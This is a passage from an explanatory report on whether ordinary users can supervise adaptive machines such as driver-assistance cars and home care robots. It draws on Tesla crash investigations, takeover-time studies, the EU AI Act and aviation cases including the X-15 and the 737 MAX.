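A machine that fits its user's habits can also mislead her about its abilities. A driver whose car has kept her preferred gap for months may conclude that it would also brake as she would in an emergency, though it has never had to. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) lists a version of this as an open problem. Researchers don't yet know when experience with one ability misleads people about another, or when personalisation reinforces a false idea of the vehicle. The paper also suggests that a pleasant conversation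 with the car after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance before the driving has improved.

Personalisation can make a machine's routine behaviour easier for the user to predict but its rare failures harder to anticipate. This is a good trade-off when the machine is learning where to put a cup, but a poor one when it is learning how closely to follow another car or how to handle medicines.

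## Can an untrained user supervise the machine and step in?

Companies that sell driver assistance rely on drivers to catch the system's rare failures, which are the ones drivers are worst at anticipating. A robot maker relies on its user in much the same way if it fits a stop button and expects an 84-year-old woman to press it.

Supervising a machine takes five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | In the car | With the home robot |
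|---|---|---|
| Watch | After an uneventful hour, the driver looks at her phone | The woman is asleep |
| Notice | Fog thickens gradually while the car drives on smoothly | One white tablet looks much like another |
| Understand | She sees a stopped lorry and assumes that the car has detected it | She thinks the robot has paused to wait for her |
| Decide | She waits to see whether the car will brake | She worries that she'll break something |
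| Act in time | She brakes too late | She can't reach the button |

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Someone who succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one in four of the machine's failures goes uncorrected.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make it harder for people to supervise a machine and step in. She was writing mainly about trained operators in process plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which often include rescuing the system when it fails.

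Taking over from the machine takes skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only been watching the automation may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

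A good decision also depends on knowing what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over without warning has no such preparation.

A person can't reliably supervise a machine by watching it. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job an "impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, since the person has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

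The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. People who buy reliable cars and home robots don't get that training. For example, a woman who lets a robot manage her medication may forget the schedule she would need to catch its mistakes.

In a 2017 tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch argued that these problems were still unresolved despite decades of research and many accident investigations.

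### What drivers do when the car steers

Roads give drivers more to look at than a control panel does, so half an hour isn't a fixed limit for driving. But drivers' attention declines as they get used to the automation. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, lent cars to 20 people for about a month. By the end, drivers whose cars helped with steering were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

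Keeping drivers' eyes on the road isn't enough either. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) hit it while looking straight at it. They had noticed it, but many had expected the car to avoid it.

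### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when a system asks for help, or the hazard appears, until the driver responds. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

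Average takeover times don't show how slowly some drivers respond. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, the slowest would have travelled about 700 metres in that time.

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not be in full control yet. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

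Before it learned anything, the invented car kept a two-second gap. If its driver needs 2.7 seconds to start braking, even that gap is too short when the car ahead brakes hard. An attentive driver with her foot near the brake would be faster, but driver assistance may give no warning, and then she also needs time to notice the problem.

### What driver monitoring achieves

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by measuring pressure on the steering wheel or filming their faces. Pressure is easy to fake. Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes* describes Tesla owners wedging oranges and water bottles into the wheel.

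Cameras are better but also have gaps. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers since 2024. According to Tesla's manual, the camera monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A driver who hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026 reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. The investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active.

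In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems, including how well they monitored drivers, and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Over the weeks, they learned to respond just before the warnings escalated, and then went back to what they were doing.

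Monitoring drivers can make them look at the road more, which is useful, but it can't detect whether they understand that the car is about to fail. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where managers used to make operators write down instrument readings to keep them alert. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### The investigations of Tesla

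The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected the largest body of evidence on failed supervision. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes for *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They excluded about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| Crashes | What happened |
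|---|---|
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit something, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or soften the impact |
| 145 | The car left the road in slippery conditions |
| 111 | The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident |

In the last group, drivers' own input turned off assistance they thought they still had. Foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker didn't intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and blamed the pairing of a capable system with weak checks on drivers' attention.

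Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 and sent them an update with more prominent warnings and extra checks. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or about 99%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, and its early analysis found crashes in cars that already had the update. An October 2026 Digital Trends timeline lists no outcome for the query.

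A later NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes involving a different product, FSD, in glare, fog and dust. One crash was fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras' view was degraded or didn't alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

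These drivers could hardly have noticed the problem from the way the car drove. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, and recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". A car does not fail obviously when it drives smoothly into fog that its cameras can't see through.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six more incidents. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which it noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had disabled the system's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening.

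A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and reports of FSD running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that the regulator was looking into 62 complaints by December. Many drivers who had accidents told the regulator that the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths from heavily redacted federal records.

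When a car crashes with its automated driving system engaged, the system may not be the cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Texas case in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that NHTSA ended an investigation of Tesla's remote-controlled driving feature after linking the feature only to low-speed incidents and accepting Tesla's software changes.

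We can't tell from the crash counts whether these systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving, because the counts leave out miles driven safely, failures that drivers caught, and some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that problems with its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Senator Markey's office points out that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications may send Tesla no data. But the investigations show that supervision by ordinary owners fails repeatedly and in recognisable ways.

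### Asking less of the person in the car

Driver assistance requires more of people than automated driving does. Automated driving systems perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, either with a person ready to take over (SAE Level 3) or without one (Level 4).

| | Driver assistance | Automated driving, human on call | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The machine, under stated conditions | The machine |
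| What the person must do | Step in at any moment, perhaps without warning | Take over when the machine asks | Nothing |
| Example | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) | Mercedes' Drive Pilot | Tesla's Cybercab |

Level 3, the middle arrangement, is rare. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* names Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system available to US consumers, who can use it only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

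United Nations rules, which many countries apply but the United States doesn't, set different conditions for the two kinds of automation that involve a driver. Regulation 171, on driver assistance, came into force in September 2024. It requires the car to warn a driver who looks away from the road for about five seconds, then escalate the warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop. Later amendments allow the systems to start some manoeuvres themselves on motorways.

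Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping with a driver ready to take over. It first applied to slow motorway traffic and now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If she hasn't responded after ten seconds, it can normally begin to stop the car. That is well above the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, though Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took longer than ten. The car's safety doesn't depend on her responding in time, although stopping in a motorway lane has its own risks.

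In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it on for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a structured safety argument, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and monitor their vehicles in use.

In a driverless service, nobody in the car can step in. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them.

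This removes the failures of supervision, but the car can still drive badly. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, which the regulator has yet to decide on. CBT News reported in November 2026 that the regulator was examining whether Waymo, another robotaxi company, had properly fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses. A passenger couldn't have corrected either fault. The company has to find such faults, and it at least has engineers and records from every car.

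### When the person at risk has the stop button

A care robot's user is often less able to intervene than a driver is. She may be asleep, confused, or across the room from the stop button.

Emergency call alarms give some evidence of whether people press a button when they need help. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year and recorded their falls. Many had call alarms, but in most of the falls that left someone on the floor for a long time, the person didn't use one. People with severe cognitive impairment were more likely to be left on the floor for a long time. Pressing a button to stop a robot would be at least as hard, because the user first has to recognise that the robot is doing something wrong.

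A button also doesn't help if the failure is too fast. A cup that tips off a table 75 cm high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, or not building the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For hot tea, a cup with a lid could be enough. A robot that gives the wrong tablet every morning fails slowly, which leaves plenty of time to intervene, but there may be nothing to prompt the user.

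Supervision works best when a failure is slow and obvious. If a robot gets stuck in the hallway, for example, its user can see the problem and has time to phone her daughter for help.

Stopping may also be dangerous. A safe state is a condition of acceptably low risk that a machine can enter when something goes wrong. For a robot vacuum, this usually means standing still. A robot that is holding the woman's forearm while she gets out of a chair can't freeze, because that may leave her half standing, and it can't let go either. Bainbridge made the same distinction between plants that can shut down cheaply and aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to keep stable.

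A standard response can go badly wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a pause button is useful only if people can tell what a system has done and when to pause it. They studied software agents used by scientists in a biology laboratory. They conclude that to intervene effectively, a person needs more than a pause button. She must also understand the system, see its actions and have real control over it, all of which the woman with the robot may lack.

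### Daughters, carers and remote staff

Someone else, such as the daughter, could supervise the robot instead. She knows her mother's habits and could check a camera from her phone, but she has a job and sleeps at night. If a meeting keeps her from reading an alert for an hour, she might still be in time to deal with a late tablet, but she would be too late for a spill.

Care staff are trained in care, but not necessarily on this robot, and they usually look after several people. Extra alarms can make their work harder. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals needed no clinical action, and warned that staff become desensitised to them. A robot that alerts the carer every time the woman refuses a reminder would add to this problem.

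A company can train and test its remote staff, so they come closest to the trained operators of a power plant. But they may be watching many machines. In 2023, Cruise said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars got remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Suppose one person looks after 20 machines, and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. On average only 0.6 machines need help at once, which sounds manageable. But two or more will need help at the same time about 12% of the time:

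1 − 0.97²⁰ − 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 0.12

Many home robots would probably need help at the same time, for example at breakfast or after a faulty update, so the queues would be longer than this.

Remote staff also lack the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get. An employee who connects to an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out what the robot is holding and where the woman is. If the picture and the command together take half a second to transmit, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm before the employee's correction reaches it. Remote staff are therefore better at advising a robot that has stopped than at intervening while it moves, and the robot has to stop safely on its own if the connection fails.

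Privacy limits what all of these supervisors can see. A camera in the bathroom could show the daughter that her mother had fallen, but the mother may reasonably refuse one. An owner who bars NEO's remote operators from a room also gives up their help there. A simple signal, such as "the robot has stopped and needs someone", protects privacy much better than continuous video and is enough for some faults, but it can't reveal a fault that the robot hasn't detected.

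### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk AI system between the company that provides it and the "deployer" that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including under foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override it and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

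Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. This would help the woman, but under Article 3(4), someone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. If her daughter buys the robot for her, neither of them is a deployer, and nobody has to appoint a competent overseer.

The gap doesn't cover every private home. If a care agency supplies the robot as part of its service, the agency is using it professionally and has to assign someone competent to supervise it. A company whose staff operate a robot remotely is arguably a deployer too, at least while they are in control. A visiting carer's status is less clear, because she works professionally with a robot that belongs to the family.

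The provider's duties also remain when there is no deployer. Article 14 allows providers to build in some safeguards and leave others to the deployer. In a private home, nobody has a duty to carry out the deployer's safeguards, so a provider that takes the article seriously should rely on built-in ones. This is better than extending Article 26 to families, since an 84-year-old can't be expected to recruit and train her own overseer.

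All of this assumes that the Act's high-risk rules apply to the robot. They generally apply to a product only if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess it. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly. Negotiators considered similar treatment for machinery when they amended the Act in 2026, so a robot's maker has to check which law covers the robot.

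The duties aren't in force yet either. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as some in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to most home robots that the Act covers.

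### Train the user, or stop relying on her?

One remedy is to train users. Jalopnik describes the case for this made by Steve Casner, a NASA researcher, and Edwin Hutchins, who both studied aviation before cars. They argue that airlines reduced accidents by teaching pilots how automation changes their job, and that drivers now need similar teaching. Casner thinks drivers need to know more as cars take over more of the driving.

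Better teaching would probably help. In the studies Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers responded faster after even one practice takeover, and a short course could at least correct the belief that the car will always warn them. But training has limits even for professionals. Casner put 18 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, and they often reported that their minds wandered when they were supposed to be monitoring. Jalopnik adds that pilots may have minutes to work out what has failed, while a driver would probably have three seconds at most.

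*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also make a problem bigger. A driver who has passed a course on her car's automation might trust it more and watch it less. If the automation adapts, the course also goes out of date. Training also cannot make someone with advanced dementia a reliable supervisor.

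The other remedy is to design the machine so that safety never depends on its user. This is the better aim for care robots, but it has drawbacks. A robot that can't confirm which tablet it is holding would have to keep it locked away until a carer came, and the woman might miss a dose. Cars would have to handle every failure themselves. Such cars are much harder to build than ones with driver assistance, and requiring them would keep some useful systems off the market. Designers also make mistakes, which Bainbridge regarded as a major source of operating problems. Driverless services still keep staff to help their cars.

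A maker can choose different remedies for different hazards. It shouldn't count on the user to deal with anything that happens faster than she can respond or that she can't see, such as a falling cup, the wrong tablet or a camera blinded by fog. When a failure is slow and obvious, the maker can reasonably ask for her help, as long as nothing dangerous happens if she doesn't give it.

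## Which parts of aviation safety practice carry over?

Airlines have dealt with inattentive supervisors and confusing automation for longer than carmakers and robot makers have, and they have done it well. Hart, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reports in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* that US airlines have cut their fatality rate by 80% since the mid-1990s.

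Aviation's safeguards depend on each other. An airline can train pilots for an aircraft because its design stays the same, and investigators can learn something from one crash about every other aircraft of that design. A safeguard that works well in an airline may therefore do little for an autonomous system in a kitchen, where the other safeguards are missing.

### Certifying a fixed design

A regulator has to approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it. Any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Every aircraft of the type must match the approved design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change that design.

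Aviation safety practice works if engineers can write down what a system should do and then test whether it does it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why machine learning makes both harder. In ordinary aviation software, engineers can trace code back to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, which engineers can't trace to requirements in the same way. Engineers also check that their tests exercise every part of the code, but almost any input exercises every neuron in a network, so one test can reach 100% coverage and reveal very little about whether the network behaves correctly.

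Freezing the network doesn't solve these problems, but it means engineers test the same network that people will use. A robot's maker could certify a frozen model in a similar way. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, the maker would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a serious failure. A hundred robots running day and night in test homes that resembled real ones could do this in under two weeks. The maker could repeat the test for each update it released, but not each time a robot learned something from the woman or her daughter.

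### The X-15 accident

Aviation engineers have tried machines that adapt in use. The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that climbed almost out of the atmosphere and came back into dense air. This made it hard to control, because the force from a tail surface depends on the dynamic pressure, *q* = ½ρ*v*², where ρ is air density and *v* is the aircraft's speed. A controller's gain, *k*, sets how far it moves the tail to correct a given error. To keep the aircraft's response the same, *k* has to fall as *q* rises, because if *q* rises tenfold and *k* doesn't change, each correction is ten times too strong.

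Most aircraft with this problem use gain scheduling, in which the controller looks up its gain in a table that engineers worked out beforehand. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which found its own gain in flight. It raised the gain until the tail began to tremble slightly, a sign that the gain was near its limit, and then lowered it a little.

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams took this aircraft up for its 65th flight. During the climb, an experiment on board caused an electrical disturbance that degraded the controls and distracted him. Near the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft drifted off its heading. One of Adams's instruments could show either roll or sideslip, and he apparently mistook one for the other, so his corrections turned the nose further away. The aircraft came back into the atmosphere sideways and began to spin while travelling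 at about five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, high enough that Adams might still have recovered. But the MH-96 had begun to swing the nose up and down, moving the tail as fast as the machinery allowed, and it didn't lower its gain as the air got thicker. The aircraft broke up above 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

NASA's investigators attributed the loss of control to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. They found that the adaptive controller's oscillation then led to the breakup. They recommended giving ground controllers a display of the aircraft's heading and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

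In 2010 Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky reanalysed the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. The MH-96 adjusted its gain by a practical rule, with no proof that the aircraft would stay stable. Control theorists have since learned to derive the adjustment rule from such a proof. In a simple textbook version, the engineer defines a quantity *V*, named a Lyapunov function after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov:

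*V* = ½*e*² + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2γ)

Here *e* is the difference between the aircraft's response, *x*, and the response that the designers want, *k*\* is the ideal gain, which nobody knows, and γ sets how fast the controller learns. For a simple aircraft model, adjusting the gain by the rule d*k*/d*t* = γ*ex* gives:

d*V*/d*t* = −*me*²

The number *m* describes how quickly the desired response settles. It is positive, so *V* can never grow, and neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. The proof fails if the real aircraft differs too much from the model or if the tail can't move as fast as the controller commands, which is what happened to the X-15. Dydek and colleagues designed a more elaborate controller that allowed for such limits. In their simulation, it kept control in conditions where a model of the MH-96 lost it.

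The simulation can't show that Adams would have lived, since he had already lost track of which way his aircraft was pointing. A stable system can also be unsafe. The hypothetical car's rule for learning its driver's following gap is stable, but it settles smoothly on a gap too short for her to brake in.

### NASA's learning controllers

NASA returned to learning controllers because a fixed one may not cope with a damaged aircraft. In the 2000s its Intelligent Flight Control System project fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes (2007) described tests in which the software imitated a jammed tail surface while a test pilot flew in formation with another aircraft. With learning switched on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch but was harder to handle in roll, where the pilot tended to overcorrect and set it rocking.

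NASA later flew three simpler adaptive controllers in a modified F/A-18 and had two pilots compare them with a controller that didn't adapt. The simplest of the three adjusted only one number for pitch and one for roll. The researchers looked specifically for bad interactions between the pilot and the adaptation.

Adaptive flight controllers were harder to certify than to fly. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA noted that gain scheduling was in service but that no controller with true learning had reached commercial use. Developers had no agreed certification process. They also lacked tools to verify that a controller would stay stable and settle on a good answer, and ways to measure its performance in abnormal conditions.

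Letting a controller learn can make the number of tests unmanageable. Suppose engineers test a fixed controller in 1,000 flight conditions. If it can instead learn any of 20 gains for each of three directions of movement, there are 8,000 combinations, and testing each one in every condition takes eight million tests. That total still ignores the order in which the controller learned things.

A robot maker can borrow the idea behind gain scheduling. The woman's robot could adapt to her by choosing only among six cup positions that engineers have tested. NASA also had test pilots in the cockpit and could switch back to a conventional controller, but a household cannot count on either safeguard.

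### What aviation regulators allow now

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers must train their models offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. Organisations must then monitor each system in service for shifts in its performance.

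Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers both supervised learning, where people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, where they don't. EASA would therefore allow more training methods, but it hasn't relaxed its limits on when training can happen. The proposal isn't binding yet. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reports that a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

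EASA's concept papers on AI are guidance for companies that want approval before formal rules exist. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and what the agency calls "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model, and developers can do it in a simulator and then freeze the result, so including it does not by itself permit aircraft to learn in flight. The agency announced no change to its position on learning in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed configuration control, keeping track of exactly which version is in use, as part of AI assurance.

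The FAA has reached much the same position through a different process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general standards first, while the FAA learns from individual applications. The FAA's initial approvals will concentrate on models that stay static after deployment. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Although this network is at level D, Collins had to document its design, training data and test results, and then agree with the FAA on how to show that it met the rules. EASA will initially keep machine learning out of software at levels A and B.

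Neither agency has permanently ruled out learning in service. But a home robot that adjusts how it handles medicines would be doing something aviation doesn't yet accept, even with trained pilots on board. European law doesn't restrict home robots in the same way. EASA wrote its proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 15 of the Act allows such systems to keep learning as long as their makers limit harmful feedback loops.

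Some departure from aviation practice is justified because a care robot has to suit one person's changing needs and an airliner doesn't. This is a good reason to let the robot learn where to put a cup, but not which pill to bring.

### Retraining people when the machine changes

Pilots of large airliners need a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, and return to the simulator regularly for checks. When a manufacturer produces a new variant of the type, the FAA evaluates how much extra training pilots of the old variant need and grades that training from A to E.

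| Level | What pilots must do | A possible equivalent for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read about the difference | A message to everyone who uses the robot |
| B | Take a course, for example on a computer | A short demonstration, which the user has to watch |
| C | Practise with the changed system on a training device | A supervised trial with an empty cup |
| D | Practise flying manoeuvres on a more capable device | A visit from a trained installer |
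| E | Train in a full simulator or the aircraft, normally for a new type rating | None: the maker shouldn't send the change |

The last column is illustrative. The valuable part of the system is assessing each change by what it demands of the person. As part of the evaluation, the FAA can have pilots who know the old variant fly the new one. A robot maker could similarly ask households used to the old software to try an update before everyone else gets it.

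Most owners would ignore a course, and the woman may not remember one. The method also needs a defined change to evaluate. If a car shortens its following gap by a few hundredths of a second after each trip, no single change is large enough for anyone to call it a new variant.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what happens when the people who set the training don't know about a change. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

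During development, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA set the difference training at Level B, so pilots of the previous 737 could qualify with a computer course. Boeing had a strong interest in avoiding simulator training because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training.

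On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but it kept reactivating. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser and switch off its electric motor, as an existing procedure required. These pilots faced several alarms at once and didn't know that MCAS existed.

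Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. After electric power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total to 346.

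Regulators grounded the MAX. Before it could fly again in the United States, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often MCAS could act. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

Training protects people only if the maker discloses what has changed, because nobody can design the right training without that information. Disclosure may still not be enough, as the second accident shows. MCAS followed a fixed rule that Boeing's engineers could have written on a page. When a robot changes itself in somebody's home, even an honest maker may not know what the robot has learned, and so can't disclose it. The maker would first have to build the robot to detect and report its own changes.

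### Second pilots and checklists

An airliner has two pilots, one flying and one monitoring. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, point out that the FAA defines both roles, whereas the role of a driver in an automated car has no formal definition. A driver may be driving, monitoring or doing neither at different points in a journey, and often has to work out which of these is required.

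A second person helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses a fault 10% of the time, independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If they rely on the same faulty display, both miss it close to 10% of the time. Backup equipment can also fail together. In 2009, ice blocked all three airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. Hart explains that the autopilot then disconnected, and the pilots had never practised flying by hand at that altitude. They couldn't work out what was wrong, and 228 people died.

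A front-seat passenger, without training as a monitor or access to the brake, can't serve as a second pilot. The daughter can't either, but she can check the robot's work independently by counting the tablets left in the packet each Sunday. She'll find missed doses this way even if the robot recorded every dose as delivered.

Pilots adopted checklists after a Boeing bomber prototype crashed in 1935 because its crew had forgotten to unlock the control surfaces. A checklist can help people who already know how to do the job, but it can't supply the knowledge. Results from surgery suggest that the setting matters too. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff adopted a safety checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced checklists.

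An older person living alone is unlikely to read out a checklist before each cup of tea, but the robot could run one itself, confirming that the lid is on the cup and the tablet came from the right compartment. The checklist will stay valid however the robot's movements change, as long as it covers results such as these and the robot can't learn to skip it.

### Reporting without blame

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

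The FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The principle suits a household well, because the daughter may not want to admit that she taught the robot to leave a hot cup near the edge, and the carer may fear for her job. But people can only report faults they recognise, and even professionals leave things out. The Lion Air aircraft had the same MCAS failure the day before it crashed. The crew on that earlier flight switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but they didn't record this in the maintenance log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew.

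A robot should therefore attach its data to a report, including what it had learned by then. Even if every household's robot behaves differently, reports from many of them could reveal a fault in the learning rule they share. For example, a maker might find that its robots stop giving medicine reminders after users dismiss several in a row.

Companies would also have to share what they find. Hart explains that airlines exchange safety lessons freely because they don't compete on safety, whereas carmakers do. That competition has helped sell safer cars, so he doubts the airlines' approach will transfer completely.

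### Investigating accidents independently

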